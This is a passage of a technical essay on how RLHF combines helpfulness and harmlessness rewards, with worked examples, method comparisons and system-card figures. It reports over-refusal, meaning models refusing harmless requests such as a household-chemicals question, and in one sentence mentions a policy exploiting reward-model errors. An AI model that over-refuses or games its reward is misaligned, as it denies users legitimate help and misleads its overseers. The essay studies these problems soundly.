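where both sums run over all possible responses. The second sum is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference. It is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. The penalty strength β sets how much reward a given departure must earn to be worthwhile.

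The best policy multiplies each reference probability by the exponential of the reward divided by β, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one:

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and rearrange it to get

r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this for r(y) turns the quantity to maximise into

β log Z − β Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π*(y)).

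The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimal policy.

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to send A, B or C, and B is partial help, which scores 4 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. With equal weights, the rewards for A, B and C are 5, 4 and 5. At a penalty strength of 1, the exponentials of these rewards are in the ratio 1 to 0.37 to 1.

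| Weight on helpfulness | Penalty strength | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 34% | 31% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 47% | 6% | 47% |
| 0.55 | 1 | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| 0.6 | 1 | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| 0.5, if B scored (6, 6) | 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Without the penalty, the choice jumps from C to A as the weight on helpfulness passes 0.5. With the penalty, the probabilities change gradually, and each weight has exactly one best policy. The penalty also leaves B with some probability, but when the reference is uniform, that probability is always below a third and approaches zero as the penalty weakens.

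B can have a higher probability if the reference model already favours it. With reference probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%, equal weights and a penalty strength of 1 give B a probability of about 60%. If the penalty strength falls below about 0.48, A and C are again each more likely than B.

The exponential makes the results sensitive to the weights. In *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026) warn that a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness may not get the behaviour they intended from weights of 0.75 and 0.25. With the uniform reference and a penalty strength of 1, those weights make A 148 times as likely as C.

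The overall size of the weights also matters now. Multiplying both weights by ten changes nothing under a plain weighted sum, but here it has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The scale of the rewards matters too. Zhong and colleagues found that their reward models' scores were a fifth the scale of a published model's, so they multiplied their scores by five. With β unchanged, this has the same effect on the best policy as dividing the penalty by five.

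### One exchange rate for every request

Kim and colleagues write the full training objective as the expected weighted reward for each request minus a penalty for that request, averaged over all the requests the model might receive. If the model can set its response probabilities for each request independently, the best policy maximises the expected weighted reward minus the penalty for each request separately, so how often a request occurs does not affect the best way to answer it.

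Every term also has the same w, so the policy trades helpfulness for harmlessness at the same rate on every request. In Anthropic's example, a person asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. Suppose an answer scores (10, 9), because the grader deducts a point for the slight risk of misuse, and a refusal scores (0, 10). Suppose also that a dangerous request has only two possible responses, A and C, that the reference policy is equally likely to answer or refuse each request, and that the penalty strength is 1.

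| Weight on helpfulness | Complies with the dangerous request | Refuses the chemicals question |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| 0.1 | 0.03% | 47.5% |

If a developer lowers w until the model almost never helps with the dangerous request, the model also refuses the chemicals question nearly half the time. A weight of 0.1 for the dangerous request and 0.5 for the chemicals question would keep both error rates low, but no single weight does.

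Harmlessness scores from comparisons measure how consistently labellers prefer one response to another, rather than how much damage a response could do. If 99% of them prefer a polite answer to a rude one, and 99% prefer a refusal to bomb instructions, each gap is about 4.6 points. A fixed exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness would be less of a problem if scores measured damage, because bomb instructions would then lose far more points than a slightly risky safety tip. Bai and colleagues recorded how strongly labellers preferred a response, but discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. They also suggest that penalising bad behaviour more heavily than the raw score does might improve a model's worst responses.

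A single preference model that recognises the type of request can avoid the fixed exchange rate, because it can judge responses to ordinary requests mainly on helpfulness and responses to suspicious ones mainly on harmlessness. But nobody can read off or adjust the rate it applies to a borderline request.

Bai and colleagues found that using a larger share of helpfulness requests helped. If their policy could have treated each request independently, and training had found the best policy, changing the mix of requests would have had no effect. The improvement suggests that at least one of these conditions didn't hold.

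### Do fixed weights miss part of the frontier?

Researchers have made apparently contradictory claims about whether training on a weighted sum of rewards can produce every Pareto optimal policy. Zhong and colleagues prove that it can if the model can represent every probability distribution over responses and if training reaches the highest possible value of the weighted sum for every choice of weights.

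Zhong and colleagues' proof relies on mixing two policies, like the lotteries between A and C. They claim that the mixture's scores are exactly the corresponding weighted average of the two policies' scores, which would make the achievable set convex. The claim holds for the expected rewards but not for the KL penalty, which they subtract from every objective.

For example, a policy that always sends A has a KL divergence of log 3, or about 1.10, from the uniform reference. At a penalty strength of 1, its scores are (8.9, −1.1). Always sending C gives (−1.1, 8.9), and the average of the two is (3.9, 3.9). But a policy that sends A or C with equal probability is closer to the reference, with a divergence of 0.41, so it scores (4.6, 4.6).

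The error doesn't affect the conclusion for this kind of training. A mixture of two policies never has a larger penalty than the average of their penalties, so it scores at least as well as their average in every objective. The downward closure is therefore convex, so every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed weights provably miss the non-convex parts of the frontier, and that this is especially serious for language models because their expected scores are complicated, non-convex functions of their parameters. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also says that a weighted sum can't recover policies in non-convex regions, but doesn't specify which policies count as achievable.

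Fixed weights miss part of a frontier that bends inwards, but a frontier doesn't have to bend inwards just because the scores are non-convex functions of the model's parameters. Suppose a model has a single parameter θ and sends A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)) and C otherwise. Each expected score is an S-shaped function of θ, which is neither convex nor concave, but the two scores always add up to 10, so the achievable points lie on a straight line. Non-convex functions can still make it harder for training to find the best parameters.

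The two sides assume different achievable sets. Weights can miss points such as B when the options are individual responses, but not when the options are all probability distributions over responses. The set of distributions a particular network can produce lies somewhere between these cases. Zhong and colleagues assume the network can produce every distribution. Neither Lu and colleagues nor Bao and colleagues identify a Pareto optimal policy of a language model that no weights select. Whether fixed weights are enough for a given model therefore depends on its capacity, how well training works, and whether expected rewards are what the developer cares about.

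### Capacity

It isn't enough for the model to randomise. It must also be able to represent mixtures of its policies. Suppose that a response has two halves, each of which either complies or refuses. Two complying halves score (10, 0), two refusing halves score (0, 10), and an incoherent combination scores (0, 0). If a model decides on each half independently and complies with probability p, its expected scores are

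(10p², 10(1 − p)²).

This is the same inward-bending curve as in the example of hours with increasing returns, and a weighted sum finds only its two ends. A model that takes the first half into account when writing the second can instead make the halves match. If it complies throughout half the time and refuses throughout the rest of the time, its expected scores are (5, 5).

Language models have this ability because they choose each word based on the previous ones. Zhong and colleagues therefore regard their first assumption as easy to satisfy. That is plausible for any one request, but less so for all possible requests at once, since the model has a fixed number of parameters to share among them. Developers also often adjust only a small set of added parameters, such as the nearly 20 million added to a 7-billion-parameter model in an example from Zhong and colleagues. They report that adjusting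 an even smaller set worked about as well as adjusting the whole model, but good average performance doesn't show that a model can represent every mixture. If it can't, some trade-offs could be unreachable with any weights, as in the narrow multi-task networks. Developers can apply the same remedy by choosing at random, once per conversation, between two models trained with different weights.

### Optimisation

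The formula for the best policy gives the policy that training would produce if it succeeded completely. Kim and colleagues note that this exact optimum is generally unavailable in language model fine-tuning, so they compare policies with what the training method can achieve in practice.

The policy that Bai and colleagues trained must have been very far from the one the formula predicts. They used a penalty strength β of 0.001. Under the formula, a one-point lead in score would then multiply a response's odds by e^1000, so the policy would almost always send the highest-scoring response. In practice, the KL divergence was typically below 100, so the penalty was below 0.1 points, and the team thought it might be unnecessary. How far the policy moved probably depended much more on how long they trained it than on β.

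Bai and colleagues also had a good reason not to train the policy to the optimum. They split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used only one of the models to train the policy. The two models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's mistakes. Zhong and colleagues' theorem requires full optimisation of the rewards, but a developer with imperfect reward models may get better responses by stopping early.

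Stopping training early can shift the trade-off towards whichever objective is easier to learn, which for Bai and colleagues was harmlessness. Lu and colleagues similarly say that models working on mathematical problems learn to be concise sooner than they learn to be accurate. This difference in learning speed is a better argument for changing the weights during training than non-convex frontiers are. It also fits Lu and colleagues' report that changing the weights helped little in models where shorter answers were less accurate, even though an inward bend in the frontier would matter most when objectives conflict in this way.

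### Expected rewards and individual responses

The theorem covers only expected scores, even if the model has unlimited capacity and is trained perfectly. The policy that sends A and C 42% of the time each averages about 4.8 on each objective, better than B on both, but a developer who judges each response separately may still prefer B.

Bao and colleagues also object that in a weighted sum, enough helpfulness can make up for a serious safety violation. This problem doesn't depend on the shape of the frontier. In an earlier example, full instructions with a safety warning scored 10 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. With equal weights, they get a reward of 5.5, while a refusal gets 5. A larger weight on harmlessness would reverse this ranking, but it would also make the model refuse more requests like the chemicals question.

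Randomising also stops helping if the software that runs the model always returns its most likely response. When the reference is uniform, this response is A or C for every weight and penalty strength. B is then Pareto optimal again, but no choice of weights produces it.

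## Other ways to combine the two rewards in training

Training on a weighted sum of rewards makes B, the partial help that scores (4, 4), rarer as training approaches its optimum. Some alternatives combine each response's two scores before averaging, which can make B the best response. Others work with a policy's average scores and, if the model is flexible enough and training succeeds, end up at policies that some weighted sum would also produce, although they may make a good policy easier to find.

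### Combining the scores of each response

OpenAI's safe-completions training, described by Yuan and colleagues, multiplies a response's helpfulness and safety scores to get its reward. The table compares this rule with others, using the same uniform reference policy and penalty strength of 1 as before. Its entries for the product rule use the square root of the product, which keeps the rewards on a scale from 0 to 10.

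| Rule | A (10, 0) | B (4, 4) | C (0, 10) | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 5 | 4 | 5 | 16% |
| Square root of the product | 0 | 4 | 0 | 96% |
| Helpfulness if harmlessness is at least 3, otherwise 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 96% |
| Sum of log-sigmoids, reference level 3 | −3.05 | −0.63 | −3.05 | 85% |

Mixing A and C no longer helps, because each response gets its reward before any averaging takes place.

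A product can also handle two requests that a weighted sum handles badly. Suppose a refusal scores (1, 10), because it at least gives a reason. If the only alternative on a dangerous request is A, a policy trained on the product complies about 4% of the time. It refuses the question about household chemicals, where an answer scores (10, 9), about 0.2% of the time. A policy trained on a weighted sum that makes it comply equally rarely with the dangerous request refuses the chemicals question about 7% of the time.

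The extra point for the refusal is necessary. If the refusal scored (0, 10), its product would be 0, the same as A's, and the policy would comply with the dangerous request half the time. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by counting safe alternatives and well-reasoned refusals as helpful.

The log-sigmoid rule suits reward models whose scores can be negative. It subtracts a reference level from each score and takes the logarithm of 1/(1 + exp(−r)), where r is the difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is the log-probability that labellers prefer the response to one at the reference level. Points far above that level add almost nothing, while each point far below it lowers the reward by about one. The result depends on the level chosen. With a reference level of 9, B's reward is −10.0 and A's is −9.3, so B loses.

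Meta switched between the two rewards when it trained Llama 2 in 2023. It used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to elicit unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. On an untagged prompt, A, B and C would get 0, 4 and 0, so B would win. On a tagged prompt they would get 0, 4 and 10, so C would win. If Meta had tagged the chemicals question, the refusal would have beaten the answer by 10 to 9. The outcome for such requests therefore depends on how well the tags separate dangerous prompts from ones that only look dangerous.

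The training algorithm can also change the exchange rate without anyone intending it. Group-based methods such as GRPO sample several responses to a request, subtract the group's average reward from each and divide by the group's standard deviation. If one reward model's scores vary much more than the other's, they dominate the total. Normalising each reward separately before adding them prevents this, but it erases real differences in importance. Suppose a group contains two answers to the chemicals question that score (10, 9) and two refusals that score (0, 10). The equal-weight totals are 9.5 and 5, so training favours the answers. After separate normalisation, the answers get +1 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and the refusals get the reverse. Every total is 0, so the ten-point gain no longer outweighs the one-point loss. Scaling each reward by its spread over the whole dataset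 would avoid this.

A developer can also keep the weighted sum in training and apply a different rule when choosing which response to send. The policy in the first row of the table produces B 16% of the time, but if the software samples eight responses and sends the one with the highest product of the two rewards, the user gets B about 74% of the time. Training that accounts for this selection only has to keep B likely enough to appear among the samples.

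### Limits on average harmlessness

Safe RLHF, a method from 2023, maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm. The weight on harmlessness is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the policy's harm is above the limit and falls while it is below.

The limit applies to the average, so this method doesn't favour B. Suppose average harmlessness must be at least 3, with the same reference policy and penalty as before. The multiplier then settles at about 0.91, and the policy sends A about 66% of the time, B 6% and C 27%. Fixed weights in the ratio 1 to 0.91 would give the same policy if the penalty strength were scaled to match. The limit's advantage is that the developer chooses a level of harmlessness and training finds the weight.

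Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, compared Safe RLHF with several other methods. They trained Mistral-7B on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and scored its responses to test prompts with the same reward models used in training. The last row shows GAPO, their own method, which adjusts the gradients of the two objectives.

| Training | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness | Share of responses scored harmless |
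|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.33 | 1.78 | 69% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | −11.77 | 39% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 13.05 | 99% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68% |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 | 80% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 7.92 | 84% |

Safe RLHF required an average harmlessness of at least 0. The original model already met this requirement, and Li and colleagues suspect that the multiplier fell quickly as a result, leaving little reason to improve harmlessness further. The final policy also met the requirement, although about a third of its responses counted as harmful. A developer who cares about each response would need a different requirement, not just a better way to set the multiplier.

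The table also suggests that Safe RLHF didn't fully solve its own optimisation problem. GAPO's policy met the same limit and was more helpful, so Safe RLHF should have found a policy at least as good, unless GAPO's policy had a much larger KL penalty.

Part of the difficulty is that the policy and the multiplier keep adjusting to each other. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with two responses, one of which is helpful but may make up at most 30% of the output. The reference policy already produces the helpful response 30% of the time, the penalty strength is 0.05, and the right multiplier is 1. With a multiplier of 0.9, the best policy produces the helpful response 76% of the time, but with 1.1 the share falls to 5%. A small error in the multiplier causes a large change in the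 policy, which then pushes the multiplier too far the other way. In their simulation, the standard updates never settled.

Their remedy is to extrapolate the multiplier's gradient, using 2g − g′ in the update, where g is the latest gradient and g′ is the one before it. Suppose the policy missed its harmlessness limit by 3 points at one step and by 1 at the next. A standard update would keep raising the multiplier, but the extrapolated shortfall is 2 × 1 − 3 = −1, so the new method begins to lower the multiplier before the policy overshoots. Li, Ju and Shroff prove that a version that extrapolates both the policy and multiplier updates converges to the best policy if it can set response probabilities directly. For a neural network, they prove only that it converges to somewhere near the best policy.

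They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on about 27,000 prompts. The extrapolated version met the safety limit with competitive helpfulness, while the standard version became less safe. However, they deliberately chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable. They also trained the policy with ordinary PPO updates and extrapolated only the multiplier, so the proof doesn't exactly cover the algorithm they tested. The experiment is good evidence that extrapolation stabilises training at large step sizes, but it includes no comparison with fixed weights.

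### Putting harmlessness first

Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *SPA*, argue that on high-stakes requests, such as those about self-harm, a model should meet a standard of harmlessness before it tries to be more helpful. Their method needs no human labels:

1. The model writes several responses to each prompt and scores each one for harmlessness and helpfulness.
2. Using these responses and scores, it writes a refined response and scores that too.
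3. A filter keeps the prompt only if the refined response beats all the others on both scores. It also discards prompts where the scores vary too much or not at all.
4. The remaining responses form pairs. The more harmless response is the preferred one, and helpfulness breaks ties.
5. The model trains on these pairs, with more emphasis on pairs that have a large gap in total score.

The pairing rule in step 4 is stricter than the stated aim. With a standard of 4 for harmlessness, B would be the best of the three responses, because it meets the standard and is more helpful than C. The rule instead ranks C above B and B above A.

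Step 5 then reintroduces a weighted sum, because it measures the gap by adding the two scores with equal weights. C and A both total 10, so a pair that prefers C to A has no influence on training. The filter in step 3 ensures that the refined response is better on both scores, so any weighted sum with positive weights would also prefer it to the others. Much of what the model learns from these pairs is how to improve on both objectives at once, and the order of priority affects only pairs of the original responses.

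This may explain why helpfulness rose along with harmlessness. The table shows how GPT-4o scored Llama-3.1-8B's responses to SafeRLHF prompts. The "soups" average the parameters of models trained for different objectives. In self-criticism, the model evaluates and improves its own responses.

| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9.62 | 5.23 |
| Soup, 6 to 4 in favour of harmlessness | 9.87 | 6.14 |
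| Soup, 9 to 1 in favour of harmlessness | 9.90 | 6.17 |
| Self-criticism | 9.65 | 7.68 |
| SPA | 9.90 | 7.14 |

SPA matched the better soup on harmlessness and was clearly more helpful. But the soups are a weak benchmark, since changing the ratio from 6:4 to 9:1 hardly changed either score. Huang and colleagues didn't compare SPA with reinforcement learning on a weighted sum.

The results were less consistent on WildGuard, a harder set of prompts. After training on WildGuard, SPA scored 8.85 for harmlessness and 6.22 for helpfulness. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone was more harmless, at 9.79, but much less helpful, at 3.20. When Huang and colleagues trained SPA on SafeRLHF and tested it on WildGuard, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29 and helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26. That loss of helpfulness is acceptable if harmlessness has strict priority, but a developer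 who judges models by a weighted sum might not accept it.

### Serving users with different weights

Training a new model for every user's weights would take a lot of compute. Zhong and colleagues' Panacea trains one model that takes the weights as an input. Rewarded soups, from 2023, trains one model per objective and averages their parameters in proportion to the weights. In Li and colleagues' tests on Mistral-7B, averaging a helpful model and a harmless model in this way produced worse results than training directly on a weighted sum.

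Averaging parameters has no exact connection with averaging rewards, but multiplying probabilities does. If each model is the best policy for its own objective, its response probabilities are proportional to π₀(y) exp(rᵢ(y)/β). Raising each model's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplying them and rescaling gives

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp((w₁r₁(y) + w₂r₂(y))/β),

which is the best policy for the weighted sum. Multi-objective decoding, or MOD, uses this formula as the model writes. It needs no further training, but it has to run every model at once, and combining probabilities word by word only approximates the formula for whole responses.

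A developer could also train a small portfolio of models at different weights and give each user the one whose weights are closest to theirs, an approach that Kim and colleagues study. If scores run from 0 to 10, changing the helpfulness weight by 0.1 changes any policy's total by at most 1 point, so the gap between two policies changes by at most 2 points. With five models trained at helpfulness weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, every user would get a total within 2 points of the best possible for their weights, and often much closer.

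All of these methods aim to reproduce weighted-sum policies cheaply, so they don't make B any easier to reach.

### Aiming for balanced averages

A user may want balance without knowing which weights would produce it. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, let the user specify a target such as

(w₁V₁^p + w₂V₂^p)^(1/p) ≥ c,

where V₁ and V₂ are a policy's average rewards after the KL penalty. A p of 1 gives a weighted sum, and lower values give more importance to the worse objective. The algorithm solves a series of weighted-sum problems. After each one, it finds the nearest point that meets the target and uses the direction towards that point as the next set of weights.

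This example uses p = 0.5, equal weights and c = 5, and leaves out the penalty. If the first problem returns A, at (10, 0), the nearest point in the target region lies mostly in the direction of more harmlessness, so the next weights are about 0.27 on helpfulness and 0.73 on harmlessness. These weights select C. The average of A and C is (5, 5), which meets the target, so the procedure has found an even lottery between A and C without selecting B.

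Xiong and Singh tested a practical version on LLaMA2-7B with reward models for harmlessness and helpfulness. It used MOD to solve each weighted-sum problem and took seven rounds. They measured how far the average rewards were from the target, with p and c both set to 0.5.

| Weights (harmlessness, helpfulness) | Soup | MOD | Xiong and Singh | Non-linear reward for each response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
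| 0.1, 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| 0.3, 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 1.46 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1.31 |
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| 0.9, 0.1 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 0.18 | 1.53 |

Their method came closest every time. But each policy it tries is a MOD policy for some weights, so the gain over MOD comes from searching for better weights. The MOD baseline reused the weights from the target formula, which mean something different in MOD.

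The last column is only weak evidence against rules that combine the scores of each response, because the test measured average rewards, which those rules don't try to balance. Xiong and Singh also had to replace negative rewards with 0 before applying the formula. They suspect this removed the training signal, because a slightly bad response and a terrible one then look the same. A log-sigmoid would give the two responses different values.

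### Changing the weights during training

GAPO modifies multiple-gradient descent, which improves both objectives by the same amount at each step. That can slow progress on an objective with a lot of room to improve when the other has little left. GAPO divides each gradient by its length before combining them. In the earlier example, with loss gradients (10, 0) and (−1, 2), multiple-gradient descent lowered both losses by about 0.032. With the same learning rate, GAPO lowers the first by 0.028 and the second by 0.006, in proportion to the lengths of their gradients.

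A variant called P-GAPO multiplies each normalised gradient by the user's preference for that objective and adds the results. These preferences work differently from ordinary weights. At any Pareto optimal point between the two ends of a smooth frontier, the gradients point in opposite directions, so preferences of 0.6 and 0.4 leave a net push of 0.2 towards the favoured objective. With exact gradients and unlimited time, P-GAPO would move all the way to the favoured objective's end of the frontier. The balance it reaches in practice therefore depends partly on when training stops.

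Li and colleagues found that P-GAPO usually did better than fixed weights when the preference for helpfulness was 0.4 or 0.6, but slightly worse at 0.2 and 0.8. It's impossible to tell from their reward models' scores alone whether training exploited those models' mistakes, but GPT-4o also rated GAPO above Safe RLHF on a separate set of prompts.

*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) proposes PAMA, a method that avoids computing a separate gradient for each objective. It works with advantages, which measure how much better a response is than expected. PAMA replaces negative advantages with 0, then chooses the weights that make the weighted average of the advantages as small as possible, so the result is always the smallest advantage. Applied to one response at a time, this rule reinforces a response only if it is better than expected on every objective.

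That can stop training too soon. A policy that sends A, B and C equally often averages about 4.67 on both objectives. A and C each fall below this on one objective and B falls below it on both, so PAMA reinforces none of them. Yet sending A and C half the time each would raise both averages to 5. If B scored (6, 6), both averages would be about 5.33, and PAMA would make B more common because it beats both.

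In He and Maghsudi's experiments, PAMA did better than fixed weights and a version of multiple-gradient descent on models from GPT-2 to LLaMA-2 7B. The tests paired response length with positive sentiment, humour or harmlessness, so they didn't cover the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Lu and colleagues reimplemented PAMA for mathematics problems, with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity. Its accuracy was about 36%, compared with 83% for fixed weights under GRPO, and its answers were almost three times as long.

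Lu and colleagues propose two methods. The first multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model has extended the frontier found so far. The factor scales all the objectives equally, so the ratios between their weights stay the same. Standard GRPO cancels the factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation. Lu and colleagues report that, under GRPO with accuracy-focused weights, the method improved accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% and shortened answers, but this may be due to chance unless they changed that step. Under another algorithm, RLOO, the method with the same weights produced longer and less clear answers than the baseline.

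The second method does change the proportions, by raising the weight of an objective whose gradient is large or points the same way as the others'. The table gives average accuracy, length in tokens and clarity for Qwen3-8B. The fixed weights are 0.25 for accuracy and 0.375 each for brevity and clarity. The last column comes from the experiments on the first method, which used a constant learning rate, among other differences.

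| Algorithm | Fixed weights | Gradient-based weights | Fixed weights, other training settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.835, 842, 0.950 | 0.836, 650, 0.980 | 0.837, 650, 0.970 |
| REINFORCE | 0.755, 1,361, 0.825 | 0.802, 1,202, 0.868 | 0.778, 676, 0.985 |
| RLOO | 0.830, 824, 0.940 | 0.820, 701, 0.980 | 0.830, 565, 0.967 |

The adaptive method did better than fixed weights with the same settings on every measure except accuracy under RLOO. But changing the training settings shortened the answers at least as much as adapting the weights did. Under GRPO, the fixed weights in the last column almost match the adaptive result.

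Lu and colleagues motivate their methods by claiming that fixed weights miss non-convex parts of the frontier. Evidence for this would be a Pareto optimal policy that doesn't maximise the weighted sum for any choice of weights. They report that their frontiers dominate those of the baselines, but this doesn't support the claim, because a policy that maximises a sum with positive weights is Pareto optimal whatever the shape of the frontier. If another policy beats one trained with fixed positive weights on every objective, then training didn't reach the maximum, the other policy incurred a larger KL penalty, or the results on test data differ from those in training.

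Better weights could also explain part of the gain. During training, the weight on brevity fell to about 0.2, while none of the fixed settings put it below 0.25. A new run like Gama and Grassi's, with the adaptive method's final weights held constant, would help separate the explanations. If it recovered most of the gain, the adaptive method would be useful mainly as a way to find good fixed weights.

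## Combining helpfulness and harmlessness scores in evaluation

In training, an optimiser searches a huge range of policies, and a mixture of two policies is usually another policy it could find. An evaluation ranks only a few finished models, without the mixtures that would fill the gaps between their scores, so a weighted sum can easily miss a good model.

Suppose that helpfulness is the percentage of harmless requests that a model answers usefully, and harmlessness is the percentage of harmful requests that it handles safely. Three models have the following scores, helpfulness first:

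- X: (90, 60)
- Y: (70, 85)
- Z: (80, 72)

None of X, Y and Z dominates another. With a weight of w on helpfulness, X totals 60 + 30w, Y totals 85 − 15w and Z totals 72 + 8w.

| Weight on helpfulness | X | Y | Z | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 72 | 79 | 75.2 | Y |
| 0.5 | 75 | 77.5 | 76 | Y |
| 5/9 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.4 | X and Y tie |
| 0.6 | 78 | 76 | 76.8 | X |
| 0.7 | 81 | 74.5 | 77.6 | X |

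Z beats X only if w is below about 0.545 and beats Y only if w is above about 0.565, so no weight ranks it first. Its harmlessness score is only half a point below the midpoint of X and Y, which is (80, 72.5). With a harmlessness score of 73, Z would lead for weights between 0.545 and 0.565. If the harmlessness score came from 400 prompts, its standard error would be about 2 points, so we couldn't tell from the evaluation whether Z is unsupported.

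### Rescaling the scores

Rescaling the scores can change which model leads, even if the stated weights stay the same. At equal weights, Y beats X by 77.5 to 75. Suppose the evaluator stretches only the helpfulness scores, so that the least helpful of the three models gets 0 and the most helpful gets 100. Each original point of helpfulness now counts five times as much, so the equal weights act like weights of 5/6 on helpfulness and 1/6 on harmlessness in the original scores. X now wins by 80 to 42.5.

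Stretching both scores in this way gives X (100, 0), Y (0, 100) and Z (50, 48). X and Y now tie at equal weights. Because the original scores had ranges of 20 and 25 points, equal weights on the stretched scores are equivalent to weights of 5/9 and 4/9 on the original ones.

The ranking can then depend on a model that nobody would choose. Adding a fourth model at (40, 60) widens the helpfulness range to 50 points, and Y beats X by 80 to 50. If the fourth model scores (70, 20) instead, X beats Y by about 81 to 50. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the ends of each scale before seeing any results.

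### Using two models instead of one

A company could use both X and Y and toss a coin for each request. The pair would average (80, 72.5), half a point better than Z on harmlessness. This is a poor reason to reject Z, because the company would have to run two models and users could resend a harmful request, as they could with the lottery between A and C.

Sorting the requests works much better than tossing a coin, because the two scores come from different kinds of request. If a filter sent every harmless request to X and every harmful one to Y, the pair would score (90, 85). A filter that sorted 90% of each kind correctly would still score (88, 82.5), provided its mistakes were unrelated to the models' own. A good filter therefore gives a company a real alternative to Z, but only if the company can deploy both models.

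### What the tests count

Evaluations have to catch two opposite mistakes: helping with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* listing describes a test for the first mistake, with 400 harmful requests and a classifier that judges each reply. The lab's *XSTest* listing describes 450 prompts, including some that only sound dangerous and similar ones that are unsafe. The lab marks both tests as saturated, so they probably no longer separate the best models well. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) included both tests in one suite.

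How often a model refuses harmless prompts is a poor guide to how often it complies with harmful ones. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 models with publicly available weights and found a correlation of only −0.03 between the two error rates. The table shows results for five of the models on OR-Bench, a test built around harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones.

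| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave unsafe content for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Airavata refused two fifths of the harmless requests and still produced unsafe content for more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Qwen did better than Llama on both measures. These are small, older models, but their results show that a model can do worse on one objective without doing better on the other. Improving one objective requires giving up some of the other only when a model is on the frontier.

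The usefulness of safe answers is harder to measure. Al Hasan and Biswas label each response as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance, but their harmful-compliance rate does not distinguish between the first two, so a bare refusal scores the same as a safe answer with good alternatives. Yuan and colleagues' four-point helpfulness scale is meant to capture this difference.

Over-refusal tests also usually score each prompt independently. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that these tests can measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts, but not whether a small change in wording would reverse its decision.

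### Separate figures

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tables. The harmless response rate is the share of harmful prompts for which the model did not facilitate the harm. Anthropic tested the models both through its API with no system prompt and with the instructions they receive on claude.ai.

| Model | Harmless responses, API | Over-refusals, API | Harmless responses, claude.ai | Over-refusals, claude.ai |
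|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 0% | 99.53% | 0.34% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 99.54% | 0.59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |

Neither Fable model dominates the other in either setting. On the API, Fable 5.1 beats Fable 5 only if avoiding over-refusals has a weight above about 0.996. On claude.ai, any weight above about 0.04 is enough, and Fable 5's 0.01-point lead on harmlessness is well within the margin of error. The setting affects this comparison far more than any plausible disagreement about weights.

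OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and Astra improves on GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 on both measures. But in a biology test by an outside organisation, SecureBio, also reported in the card, neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol dominates. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the benign ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66.2% and allowed 99%. Astra has the higher weighted sum unless the weight on benign requests is above about 0.82. The two results don't contradict each other, because SecureBio tested the models together with their safeguards, while OpenAI's chart leaves out system-level safeguards.

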